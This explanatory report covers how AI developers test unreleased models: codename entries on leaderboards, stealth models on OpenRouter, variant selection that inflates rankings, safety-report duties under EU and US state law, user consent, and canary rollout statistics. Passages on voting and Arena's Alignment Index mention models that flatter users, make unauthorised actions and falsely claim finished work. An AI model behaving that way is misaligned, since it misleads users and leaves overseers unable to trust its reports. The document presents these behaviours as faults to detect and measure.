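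The label on an entry may be misleading. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，"AI减速"又成空话* (September 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Arena entry labelled "gemini-3.8-flash" that wrote code much better than the Gemini 3.8 Flash Google had released two weeks earlier. Developers suspected it was the unreleased Gemini 4 Pro, which Google had not confirmed.

People who can call a hidden model through an API have better evidence of who made it. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) lists several clues, including error messages, the format of message IDs and the way a model splits text into tokens. Companies split text differently, so if the token counts for a hidden model and a known one match on the same passages, the same company may well have made both.

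One developer used this method in August 2026 on "Ox Alpha", a free programming model from an unnamed company. His tool sent nine technical probes, and the model matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of them, including all four token counts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). No other company's best candidate matched more than two of the four counts. He warned that a match proves shared infrastructure, not identity, and other testers suspected Xiaomi or Microsoft. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) confirms that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.ai released on 26 August.

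A model's description of itself is weaker evidence of its origin. When "Hunter Alpha" appeared in March 2026, its replies to journalists described it as a Chinese model. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported speculation that it came from DeepSeek, but the model was not DeepSeek's.

### Stealth models on OpenRouter

Ox Alpha and Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter calls such anonymous models "stealth models". People use them for real work, often through programming agents, rather than voting on them. This lets the undisclosed developer see how the model handles long tasks that Arena's chat comparisons seldom include.

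Users get the model free but give up some control over their data. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), OpenRouter may pass prompts and answers to the company behind the model without naming that company. If the model's listing mentions training, the company keeps the full prompts and answers and may train on them. Users also grant OpenRouter a permanent, irrevocable licence to their content. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids the company to work out who the user is, but these measures do little to protect someone whose prompt contains a client's name or a secret key.

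The terms for user data have not always been clear. OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha promised the provider would keep prompts but not train on them, while its general terms for anonymous previews also allowed training. OpenCode, a programming agent that offered the same model, advertised that the provider would keep nothing. Z.ai, under its former name Zhipu AI, had been on a US trade restriction list since January 2025. Some users would surely not have sent the model their employer's code if they had known. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* advised Europeans to test Ox Alpha "with nothing that matters", because data protection law requires a contract with a named company.

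OpenRouter's terms also forbid users to publish "confidential technical information" about a stealth model's performance. Many people published scores for Ox Alpha anyway, but the rule could discourage someone from warning others about a fault.

Early scores can mislead too. One developer scored Ox Alpha above 80% on ten programming tasks, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He warned that ten tasks were too few. When he ran the full test, Ox Alpha did about as well as Sol at its medium setting.

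### Meta's 27 private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of Arena's private tests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles (Arena's term for comparisons), covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find hidden models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site and recorded how models answered questions about their identity.

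"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 privately tested model variants on Arena to Meta in March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March. Meta had 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories. Most of its researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this interest.

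Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena conversations from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge. This does limit the claim, but the researchers report that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's own.

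### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of the same model. All have the same true score, but their measured scores will differ because different people vote on different prompts. The standard error describes the typical size of these chance differences. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 measured scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true score. A developer that publishes only this score will usually overstate the model's quality because of chance.

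Arena's margins show roughly how many points that is. In September 2026, 凤凰网科技 listed Claude Fable 5's score with a margin of ±5 points after 27,189 votes. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so a variant with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 7.7 points. The table gives the expected gain from luck alone, in points, for other cases based on the same reasoning.

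| Votes per variant | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| 27,000 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A 15-point lead is a tiny difference in quality, since the leading model would win only 52% of votes against the other, but it can make a large difference in rank. In 凤凰网科技's report of the ranking for late November 2026, the seventh-place model had 1503 points and the 18th-place model had 1490, so 15 points gained by luck could lift a model from 18th to seventh or higher.

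Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Their simulation is less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Luck alone cannot produce gains that large unless each variant gets very few votes. Their simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of the gain came from choosing a variant that voters would prefer.

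### Arena's reply and the changes it made

Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily. By its own analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points, which is much closer to the 17 in the table than to 100. Arena also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep either score will keep the one that came out higher by chance.

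In response to concerns about fairness, Arena said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also disputed an estimate that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of that gap arises because the paper counts open-weight and fully open-source models separately. Its two shares add up to 38.6%.

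Arena's best argument is that luck affects a model's score less after release, as new visitors vote on the model. At first, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. Since September 2025, it has tagged any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. This is an improvement, provided readers notice the tag.

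Arena did not adopt the researchers' main proposals to publish every private score and limit each developer to a few variants, such as three at a time. Its current policy keeps the scores private and gives no fixed limit. New votes correct only for luck in the earlier scores. If a developer picks the most flattering of 27 versions, new voters will probably like the flattery as much as the earlier ones did.

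A developer using these tests to choose a version has the same problem even if it never publishes a score. It should decide beforehand how many variants to try, then retest the winner and judge it only on the new votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked above GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. But that version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one Meta had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

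Meta had partly disclosed the difference by putting "experimental" in the ranked model's name, but anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking got a different one. Arena now requires developers who offer a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. It removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.

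The same care is needed when a developer changes a model after testing it. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

### What votes reveal about safety

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, which may have little to do with how capable or safe the model is. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1503 on Arena, the same as Opus 4.6, a model from February. Fable 5.2 is far better at hard tasks, so either most visitors' prompts are too easy to show the difference or visitors cannot see it.

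Models probably lose votes for some safe behaviour. Someone who asks for help with a bad plan may prefer the model that praises it, and someone whose request is refused will usually vote for the model that complied. A visitor who believes a confident false answer will also vote for it. Arena adjusts its scores for style, but this adjustment does not identify which answer was true. Users in OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 liked the flattering model, and there is little reason to expect that Arena's voters reacted differently.

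The voters are also unusual in that they are unpaid and come because they enjoy comparing models. This makes them more careful than a random customer in some ways, but few people in a crisis would look for help on a site that gives them two anonymous answers and asks for a vote. A short comparison also can't show whether somebody becomes dependent on a model over several weeks. To include longer conversations, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats on the site into battles partway through since March 2026, and it has counted those votes since May. These battles bring in harder and longer prompts, but from the same visitors.

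Rare faults are also likely to go unnoticed, because a variant may collect only a few thousand votes. Even when a fault does appear, it cannot be identified from the votes alone, so somebody has to look for it in the conversations.

Any harmful answers in a codename test go to members of the public. Arena's visitors know they are in a test, but they cannot look up the codenamed model's safety record or complain to its maker. Some may be attackers, because Arena does not vet visitors as Anthropic vets users of its Mythos models. A developer should complete its safety evaluations before a codename test, whether or not the law treats the test as a release. It should not test a model with dangerous hacking abilities this way without the safeguards the model would have in public use.

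Codename tests can show whether a new version refuses harmless requests too often, writes awkwardly or does worse in one language, because people will vote against responses with these faults. They also supply prompts that the developer did not write. LMArena estimated in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were new. The conversations may be more useful than the votes, since the developer can use its own graders to check them for flattery, false claims and unsafe advice.

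Arena has also begun to measure some faults directly. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents that tracks, among other things, how often users express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which uses real agent sessions to measure unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of finished work. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over two of those faults, neither of which would necessarily have lost the model votes.

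## Experimental labels, legal duties and user consent

Visitors to Arena choose to take part in a test, even if they don't know whose model they are testing. Someone who picks a model marked "experimental" from a menu may only want the newest one. The label has mattered most to developers, who have used it to decide when they owe the public a safety report. Newer laws limit their ability to do that, but it is unclear how those laws apply to smaller tests, and the laws do little to ensure that users agree to take part in tests.

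### What the labels promise

"Experimental", "preview" and "beta" have no agreed definitions. Developers mostly use them to warn people not to rely on a version that may change or disappear. A product with one of these labels may have few users or many. Gmail was in beta from 2004 to 2009, and by the end tens of millions of people depended on it.

Google's Gemini models usually go from "experimental" to "preview" to general availability, but some never reach the final stage. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's safety documents, Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

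A company can release a model to millions of people and still classify the release internally as a test, because it attaches its formal duties, such as service guarantees and full documentation, to the final stage. Those people get the same bad answers from a faulty preview as they would from a faulty finished product.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone for free and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, a developer's description of how it built and tested a model.

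Google had made at least three relevant promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) list in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on major public releases that were more powerful than the existing state of the art. That October, it agreed to a G7 code of conduct that included a similar promise. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk assessments and the role of outsiders in them.

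Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because the company considered it an "experimental" release. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development, includes the quotation in its timeline *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. A Google spokesperson also told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

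A six-page card for the "preview" version, which PauseAI calls essentially the same model, followed on 16 April. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card's safety information "meager". Google told Fortune it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its commitments. A longer report came out in June.

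In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the March release, too late for AISI's findings to influence the decision to release it.

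Google can defend itself on the wording of its pledges, which mostly promised reports without setting a deadline. PauseAI has a stronger complaint about the Seoul commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in risk assessment, because Google did not answer when journalists asked about this in April.

The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for not publishing a test summary at release. If Google had tested the model well enough to offer it to everyone, it could have summarised those tests the same day and marked the summary as provisional. Google later revised the model card as the model changed, and *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), updated on 9 May, covers both the March experimental version and a newer preview.

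Like Google, OpenAI has made a safety report depend on a model's label. It published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because the model was "not a frontier model".

Google published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 in November 2025. This time it named outside testers, including AISI and Apollo Research, in its launch announcement. By then California had passed a law setting when such a report is due, and the EU had its own rules.

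### "Placing on the market" in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's main duties for a general-purpose model depend on whether it has "placed the model on the market". This means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for previews.

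The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market under the EU AI Act, including first offering it through an API, a chatbot website or a mobile app. Using a model inside a company can also count if that use is essential to a service for others. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from that exemption.

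The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large initial training run as work on the same model, so an update like OpenAI's in April 2025 would not be a new model or a second placing on the market. The developer still has to keep its documentation current. For the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, it also has to keep assessing "systemic" (large-scale) risks.

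The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the EU, has more specific rules for updates. Signing it is voluntary, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory must report to the EU's AI Office on each of its most powerful models by the time it places the model on the market. If a later deliberate change, such as further post-training or new tools, materially undermines the signatory's case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before making the change available.

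The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 working days late if the developer sends an interim version at once. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro took 16 working days. The comparison is loose because the Code's report goes to the regulator, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code's examples of safety measures also include limiting API access to vetted users and "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". A developer can therefore cite a slow rollout as evidence of care, but not as a reason to postpone the assessment, because the Code treats giving those first vetted users access as part of the release.

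### "Deploy" and "substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Giving a contractor access to red team an unreleased model therefore does not trigger the duty attached to deployment. Giving access to the developer's own staff presumably doesn't either, because they are not third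 parties. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

These large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, a release like the one in March 2025 would now require a card on the first day, and Google would have to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though not their names.

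The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts, so each company in effect sets its own threshold. A developer can change its threshold later, but it must publish any "material modification" of the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" either (DLA Piper, 2025).

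The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer could easily conclude that making a chatbot more flattering is not a substantial modification for this purpose, even if millions of people would notice the difference.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, with the same exclusion for evaluation, and also leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to the developer's framework. An earlier version counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such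 as training and evaluation.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer that fails to publish a required report there faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### Four kinds of test under these laws

The table gives the most likely reading of the three laws for a model large enough to be covered by all of them. Only the public preview is a clear case.

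| Test | European Union | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% A/B test | Probably on the market. An update needs a new assessment first if the change is material | Probably deployment. A report is due if the model is new or substantially modified |
| Codename test | Probably on the market if Europeans can use it | Unsettled; the exclusion for evaluation may apply |
| Invited alpha | Probably on the market if customers use it for their own purposes | Depends on whether testers mainly evaluate the model or use it |
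| Public preview | On the market | Deployment |

The American laws do not make clear whose purpose counts in a 1% A/B test. The developer's main purpose may be to evaluate the update, but the users are trying to write letters or fix code and usually don't know about the evaluation. If the developer's purpose were enough, a company could call almost any early release an evaluation, including one to millions of people. A court would probably be reluctant to read the exclusion that broadly, but the wording does not rule it out.

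A codename test on Arena fits the exclusion better than an anonymous model on OpenRouter, because Arena's visitors come to compare models, while many people use the OpenRouter model for ordinary work. If the exclusion does not apply, the developer must publish a transparency report on its own website with the model's release date, which would reveal the identity that the codename is meant to hide.

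An invited alpha may count as evaluation for some testers and as use for others. An academic who probes a model for weaknesses is evaluating it, while a bank that uses the same model to find flaws in its own software is mainly using it, even if it also sends the developer comments. A developer that admits both should plan for the stricter reading, which treats the alpha as use.

In the EU, it is hard to decide whether an ordinary update is a "material" change. The Code requires signatories to consider the risk of harmful manipulation, so a large increase in flattery might qualify, but a small change of tone probably would not. The safest course in every jurisdiction is to finish the assessment before the first outside user gets the update. Except in a codename test, publishing the report at that point has little downside, because the developer will need it for the full release anyway.

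### Terms of service and informed consent

None of these reports involves asking users for permission. Developers generally rely on their terms of service, in which users accept in advance that the product will change and that the company may use their data to improve it. Medical research has a much stricter standard, informed consent, under which participants must know what the study involves and what could go wrong, and be free to refuse or leave without losing anything they are entitled to. The AI Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but not for a change to a general chatbot.

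The best-known dispute about this gap concerns Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 users over one week in January 2012. For some users, Facebook left out a share of friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those that contained negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand.

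The paper stated that users had agreed to Facebook's data policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". Few critics accepted that. Nobody had told the users about the experiment or let them opt out, and the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal later published an editorial expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent.

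Facebook's defenders pointed out that the company was already choosing which posts people saw, and often changed its method without measuring the effect on anyone's mood. The experiment changed the feed slightly for one week and produced public knowledge. The average effect was tiny, but the effect on a few people with depression could have been much larger, and the paper describes no attempt to screen them out.

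### Why people object to A/B tests

People may dislike an experiment even when they would accept everything in it. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, with 16 studies and 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director put them on a poster in every procedure room. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, to find out which worked better.

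Participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone. The same pattern appeared in several other areas, though not in every scenario. The researchers suggest that people may expect experts to already know what works, or may think that consent is necessary for an experiment but not for a policy that applies to everyone.

Some researchers dispute that people dislike experiments as such. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people rated a corporate experiment no worse than the least acceptable policy it tested. The disagreement is partly about measurement, including whether each participant rates one option or all of them. Either way, a company that wants to avoid complaints may be tempted to release an update to everyone without testing it first.

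Releasing an untested update to everyone is also an experiment, but one without a control group, and it is usually worse for users than testing the update on a small group first. A 1% test exposes far fewer people to a harmful update, and the comparison makes the harm easier to detect. Asking each user for consent would add little protection when a test compares two versions that the developer has good reason to think are safe, such as two layouts for a list of sources.

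This argument covers only comparisons between acceptable options. Meyer and colleagues chose policies that most people would accept if each were proposed on its own. If a developer has reason to expect that a new version will encourage delusions or give dangerous medical advice, randomly assigning people to it is wrong even if the test is small and well designed. A control group helps measure the harm but doesn't protect the people who receive the new version. The developer can instead keep everyone on the old version while it investigates.

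OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 falls in between, because expert testers had raised doubts about the model but the company had not measured any harm. A small test would have been defensible on that evidence if OpenAI had used it to look for the problem that worried the testers, but OpenAI used it to measure whether users liked the model.

A developer can give people more choice without invalidating its test results. It can announce that it runs tests, list the kinds of change it tests and let people opt out, without telling anyone which version they have. People who opt out will differ from those who stay, so the results will be slightly less representative. If a test reveals a serious fault, the developer should tell everyone who had the faulty version, since some may have acted on its advice.

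### Minors and people in crisis

Consent is weakest for the users a bad answer could hurt most. A 14-year-old cannot validly consent to most research alone, and a parent who approved an account two years ago did not approve a change to the model's personality this month. An adult who turns to a chatbot while considering suicide is in no state to weigh a notice about product testing.

Random assignment will include vulnerable users unless the developer excludes them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a 1% test on a service with 100 million weekly users would include about 1,500 such users each week.

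A developer can exclude accounts that it knows or estimates to belong to minors from the first stages of a rollout. It can also keep the old version for conversations that show signs of crisis, if it has evidence that the old version handles them better. Both measures depend on imperfect detection, and some teenagers will be misclassified as adults.

Excluding these groups from every test would only postpone the risk, because they would all get the update at full release, when the developer would know least about its effect on them. It is safer to include them in a separate, later step, after simulated conversations and clinician reviews have shown no problem, and to have people monitor the results closely.

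The order may need to change when an update is meant to help these users, for example by recognising suicidal intent sooner. Leaving them on the old version then carries risks too, and a small randomised trial may be the best way to find out whether the new one helps. Such a trial is much closer to medical research than to a test of two layouts, so the developer should have independent experts review it beforehand and agree with them on what result would end it early.

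## Choosing the size, speed and stopping rules of a percentage rollout

Once a developer has good reason to think an update is acceptable, it can give the update to a small share of users and compare them with users who still have the old version. What it learns depends on how many conversations it checks, how long it waits and how it decides when to stop. A 1% canary may produce more than enough conversations on a large service but too few to learn much from on a small one.

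### Shadow testing

Before anyone depends on the update, the developer can also run a shadow test, which Google calls traffic teeing. The live service sends a copy of some requests to the new version, but users get the old version's answers. The developer studies the new answers and then discards them. This resembles replaying recorded conversations, but it can use the live service's own software while requests arrive, so it can reveal slow replies and overloaded servers. It can also avoid the software mismatch that OpenAI suspects caused its worst forecasts, including the one for calculator hacking.

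A shadow test requires a full extra reply for every copied request, and it cannot show how people respond to the new answers. Agents are a bigger problem because, if both versions can act, a user who asks for one restaurant booking may get two. The developer therefore has to block or simulate the new version's actions. Google also warns about shared systems. For example, if both versions use the same store of recently fetched web pages, the new one may find pages that the old one has just fetched and look faster than it is.

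### Fixing the rules first

The developer should choose its metrics and stopping rules before any user gets the update, because a team that has already seen good results will be tempted to explain away a bad one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that modify themselves, and it also suits ordinary updates. The developer freezes the new version, states what result will end the canary and decides who has the authority to end it. The developer also records the exact versions, the start and end times, the amount of traffic exposed and the reason for any rollback.

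Some companies allow changes during a rollout. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes letting engineers improve a feature during the small early steps, but not after it has reached 50% of users. The final version must go through at least one 50% step. Restarting the rollout after any change is safer for a language model, since a single line in Claude Code's system prompt once made the model measurably worse.

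A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse, even if users seem to like the update. For a chatbot, guardrails might include the rates of failed requests, false claims about tools and replies that encourage delusions. User ratings are poor guardrails on their own because people may like a harmful change.

Each guardrail also needs a margin, which is the largest rise the developer is willing to accept. An update should pass only when the data rule out any rise larger than that. Requiring only that results be "not significantly worse" is a weaker test, because a tiny canary will almost never produce a significant result.

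Each added guardrail metric raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Google recommends perhaps a dozen metrics at most, chosen because they reflect problems users would notice. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, suggests marking the most important metrics as critical, so that a bad result on any of them fails the canary regardless of the other scores.

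### Assigning users and choosing a control group

The developer should assign each person, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise someone could get the new model's answer to one question and the old model's answer to the next. The old model's input would then include the new model's text, and a fault in that text could affect the control group's results too.

Software usually assigns users to groups with a hash function, which turns each user's ID into a number that looks random but always stays the same. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 9,999. In a 1% canary, users numbered 0 to 99 get the update, and users numbered 9,900 to 9,999 form the control group. To reach 5%, the developer extends the ranges to 0–499 and 9,500–9,999, so nobody who already has the update loses it.

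Colleagues who share work may need the same version. GitLab, which makes programming tools, follows its *Model Migration Process* when it switches language models. The guide allows for this need by calling for a new model to be turned on for a small percentage of "users/groups".

Comparing the two groups' actual sizes with their planned sizes can also reveal problems. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes an automatic check for such differences in the company's own testing software. If two groups should have a million users each and one has only 990,000, chance is not a plausible explanation. The update may be crashing before it can record some users, which would leave the people with the worst experience out of the data.

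*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example schedule from Uber with five daily steps of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. At every step before the last, a control group of the same size keeps the old version, and the analysis excludes everyone else.

Equal groups prevent a statistical trap called Simpson's paradox. Suppose that both versions produce a fault in 10 of every 100,000 conversations on Friday and 20 of every 100,000 on Saturday, with the same traffic on both days. If the developer raises the update's share from 1% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, nearly all of the update's conversations will come from Saturday. Its fault rate over the two days will be 19.8 per 100,000, compared with 13.4 for the old version, although the two versions are equally good.

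Running the control group at the same time as the canary is especially important for language models, because their misbehaviour rates drift. Williams and colleagues found that these rates typically varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain some of this. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that researchers have done little formal work on canaries for models whose inputs are shifting.

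### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose a developer checks n conversations and finds no case of some fault. If the fault's true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

To rule out a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 conversations without a fault. If one fault occurs, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n for n conversations, so the developer needs about 470,000 conversations in total with no second fault.

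Many faults already occur at some rate, and the developer wants to know whether the update makes them more common. For rare faults, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The constant gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day. A 1% canary there gets a million conversations a day, and so does the control group.

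| Rise in faults per 100,000 | Conversations in each group | Time at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 23,500 | 34 minutes |
| 10 to 20 | 235,000 | Under 6 hours |
| 10 to 15 | 785,000 | 19 hours |
| 10 to 12 | 4.3 million | 4.3 days |
| 1 to 2 | 2.4 million | 2.4 days |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 24 million | 24 days |

At 20 faults per 100,000 conversations, this canary would produce about 200 cases a day. But a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear only about once every ten days. Ruling out such a failure would take 30 million clean conversations, or a month at a 1% rollout.

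A small service with 10,000 conversations a day would need 47 days to detect a rise from 10 to 20 faults per 100,000 conversations, even with a 50% split. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to expose 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours. At 5% for 48 hours, this service would collect 1,000 conversations, and a clean result could not rule out a fault that affects one conversation in 333. This test would still catch crashes. To find rare faults, the developer would have to rely on recorded conversations and on prompts chosen to provoke those faults.

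The usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate are only conventions, and they suit guardrails badly. A team that follows them accepts a 20% chance of missing a doubled fault rate in order to limit false alarms, even though a false alarm may cause only a short delay. With 257,000 conversations in each group, a one-sided test with a 10% false-alarm rate would detect the doubling 95% of the time. *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* suggests that many teams would do well to choose their error rates by considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

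### Peeking and sequential tests

These figures assume that the developer tests the results once, after collecting the planned number of conversations. Developers want to find out sooner if an update is hurting people, but testing repeatedly, called peeking, makes a false alarm more likely. With four evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, a harmless update has about a 13% chance of causing a false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the chance approaches 100% if the testing never ends.

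Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) show in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* how often repeated testing can cause false alarms. They ran 100 simulations in which the two groups were identical, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations. Their own sequential test, designed for repeated testing, raised none.

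*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) offers a similar solution for A/B tests, with p-values that remain valid no matter when someone stops the test. For rare faults, a simple sequential test can treat each new fault as a coin toss. When the canary and the control group handle equal traffic, a new fault is equally likely to come from either group if the update makes no difference. If the update doubles the fault rate, each new fault has a two-in-three chance of coming from the canary.

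The developer starts with a score of 1. Each fault in the canary multiplies the score by 4/3, which is the chance that a fault occurs in the canary if the update doubles the fault rate (2/3) divided by the chance if the update makes no difference (1/2). Each fault in the control group multiplies the score by 2/3. The developer stops the rollout if the score reaches 20. A harmless update has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however often the developer checks.

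If the true rate goes from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the score reaches 20 after about 55 faults on average, or roughly 183,000 conversations in each group. If the update makes the fault ten times as common, about 14 faults are enough, and the 1% canary in the example would produce them in under 20 minutes. Lindon and Malek developed more general tests for such counts in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020).

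The developer also needs a rule for stopping when nothing is wrong, because a test that can only raise alarms might run forever on a good update. Lindon and colleagues set a tolerance in advance and end the test once the data show that any difference is within it.

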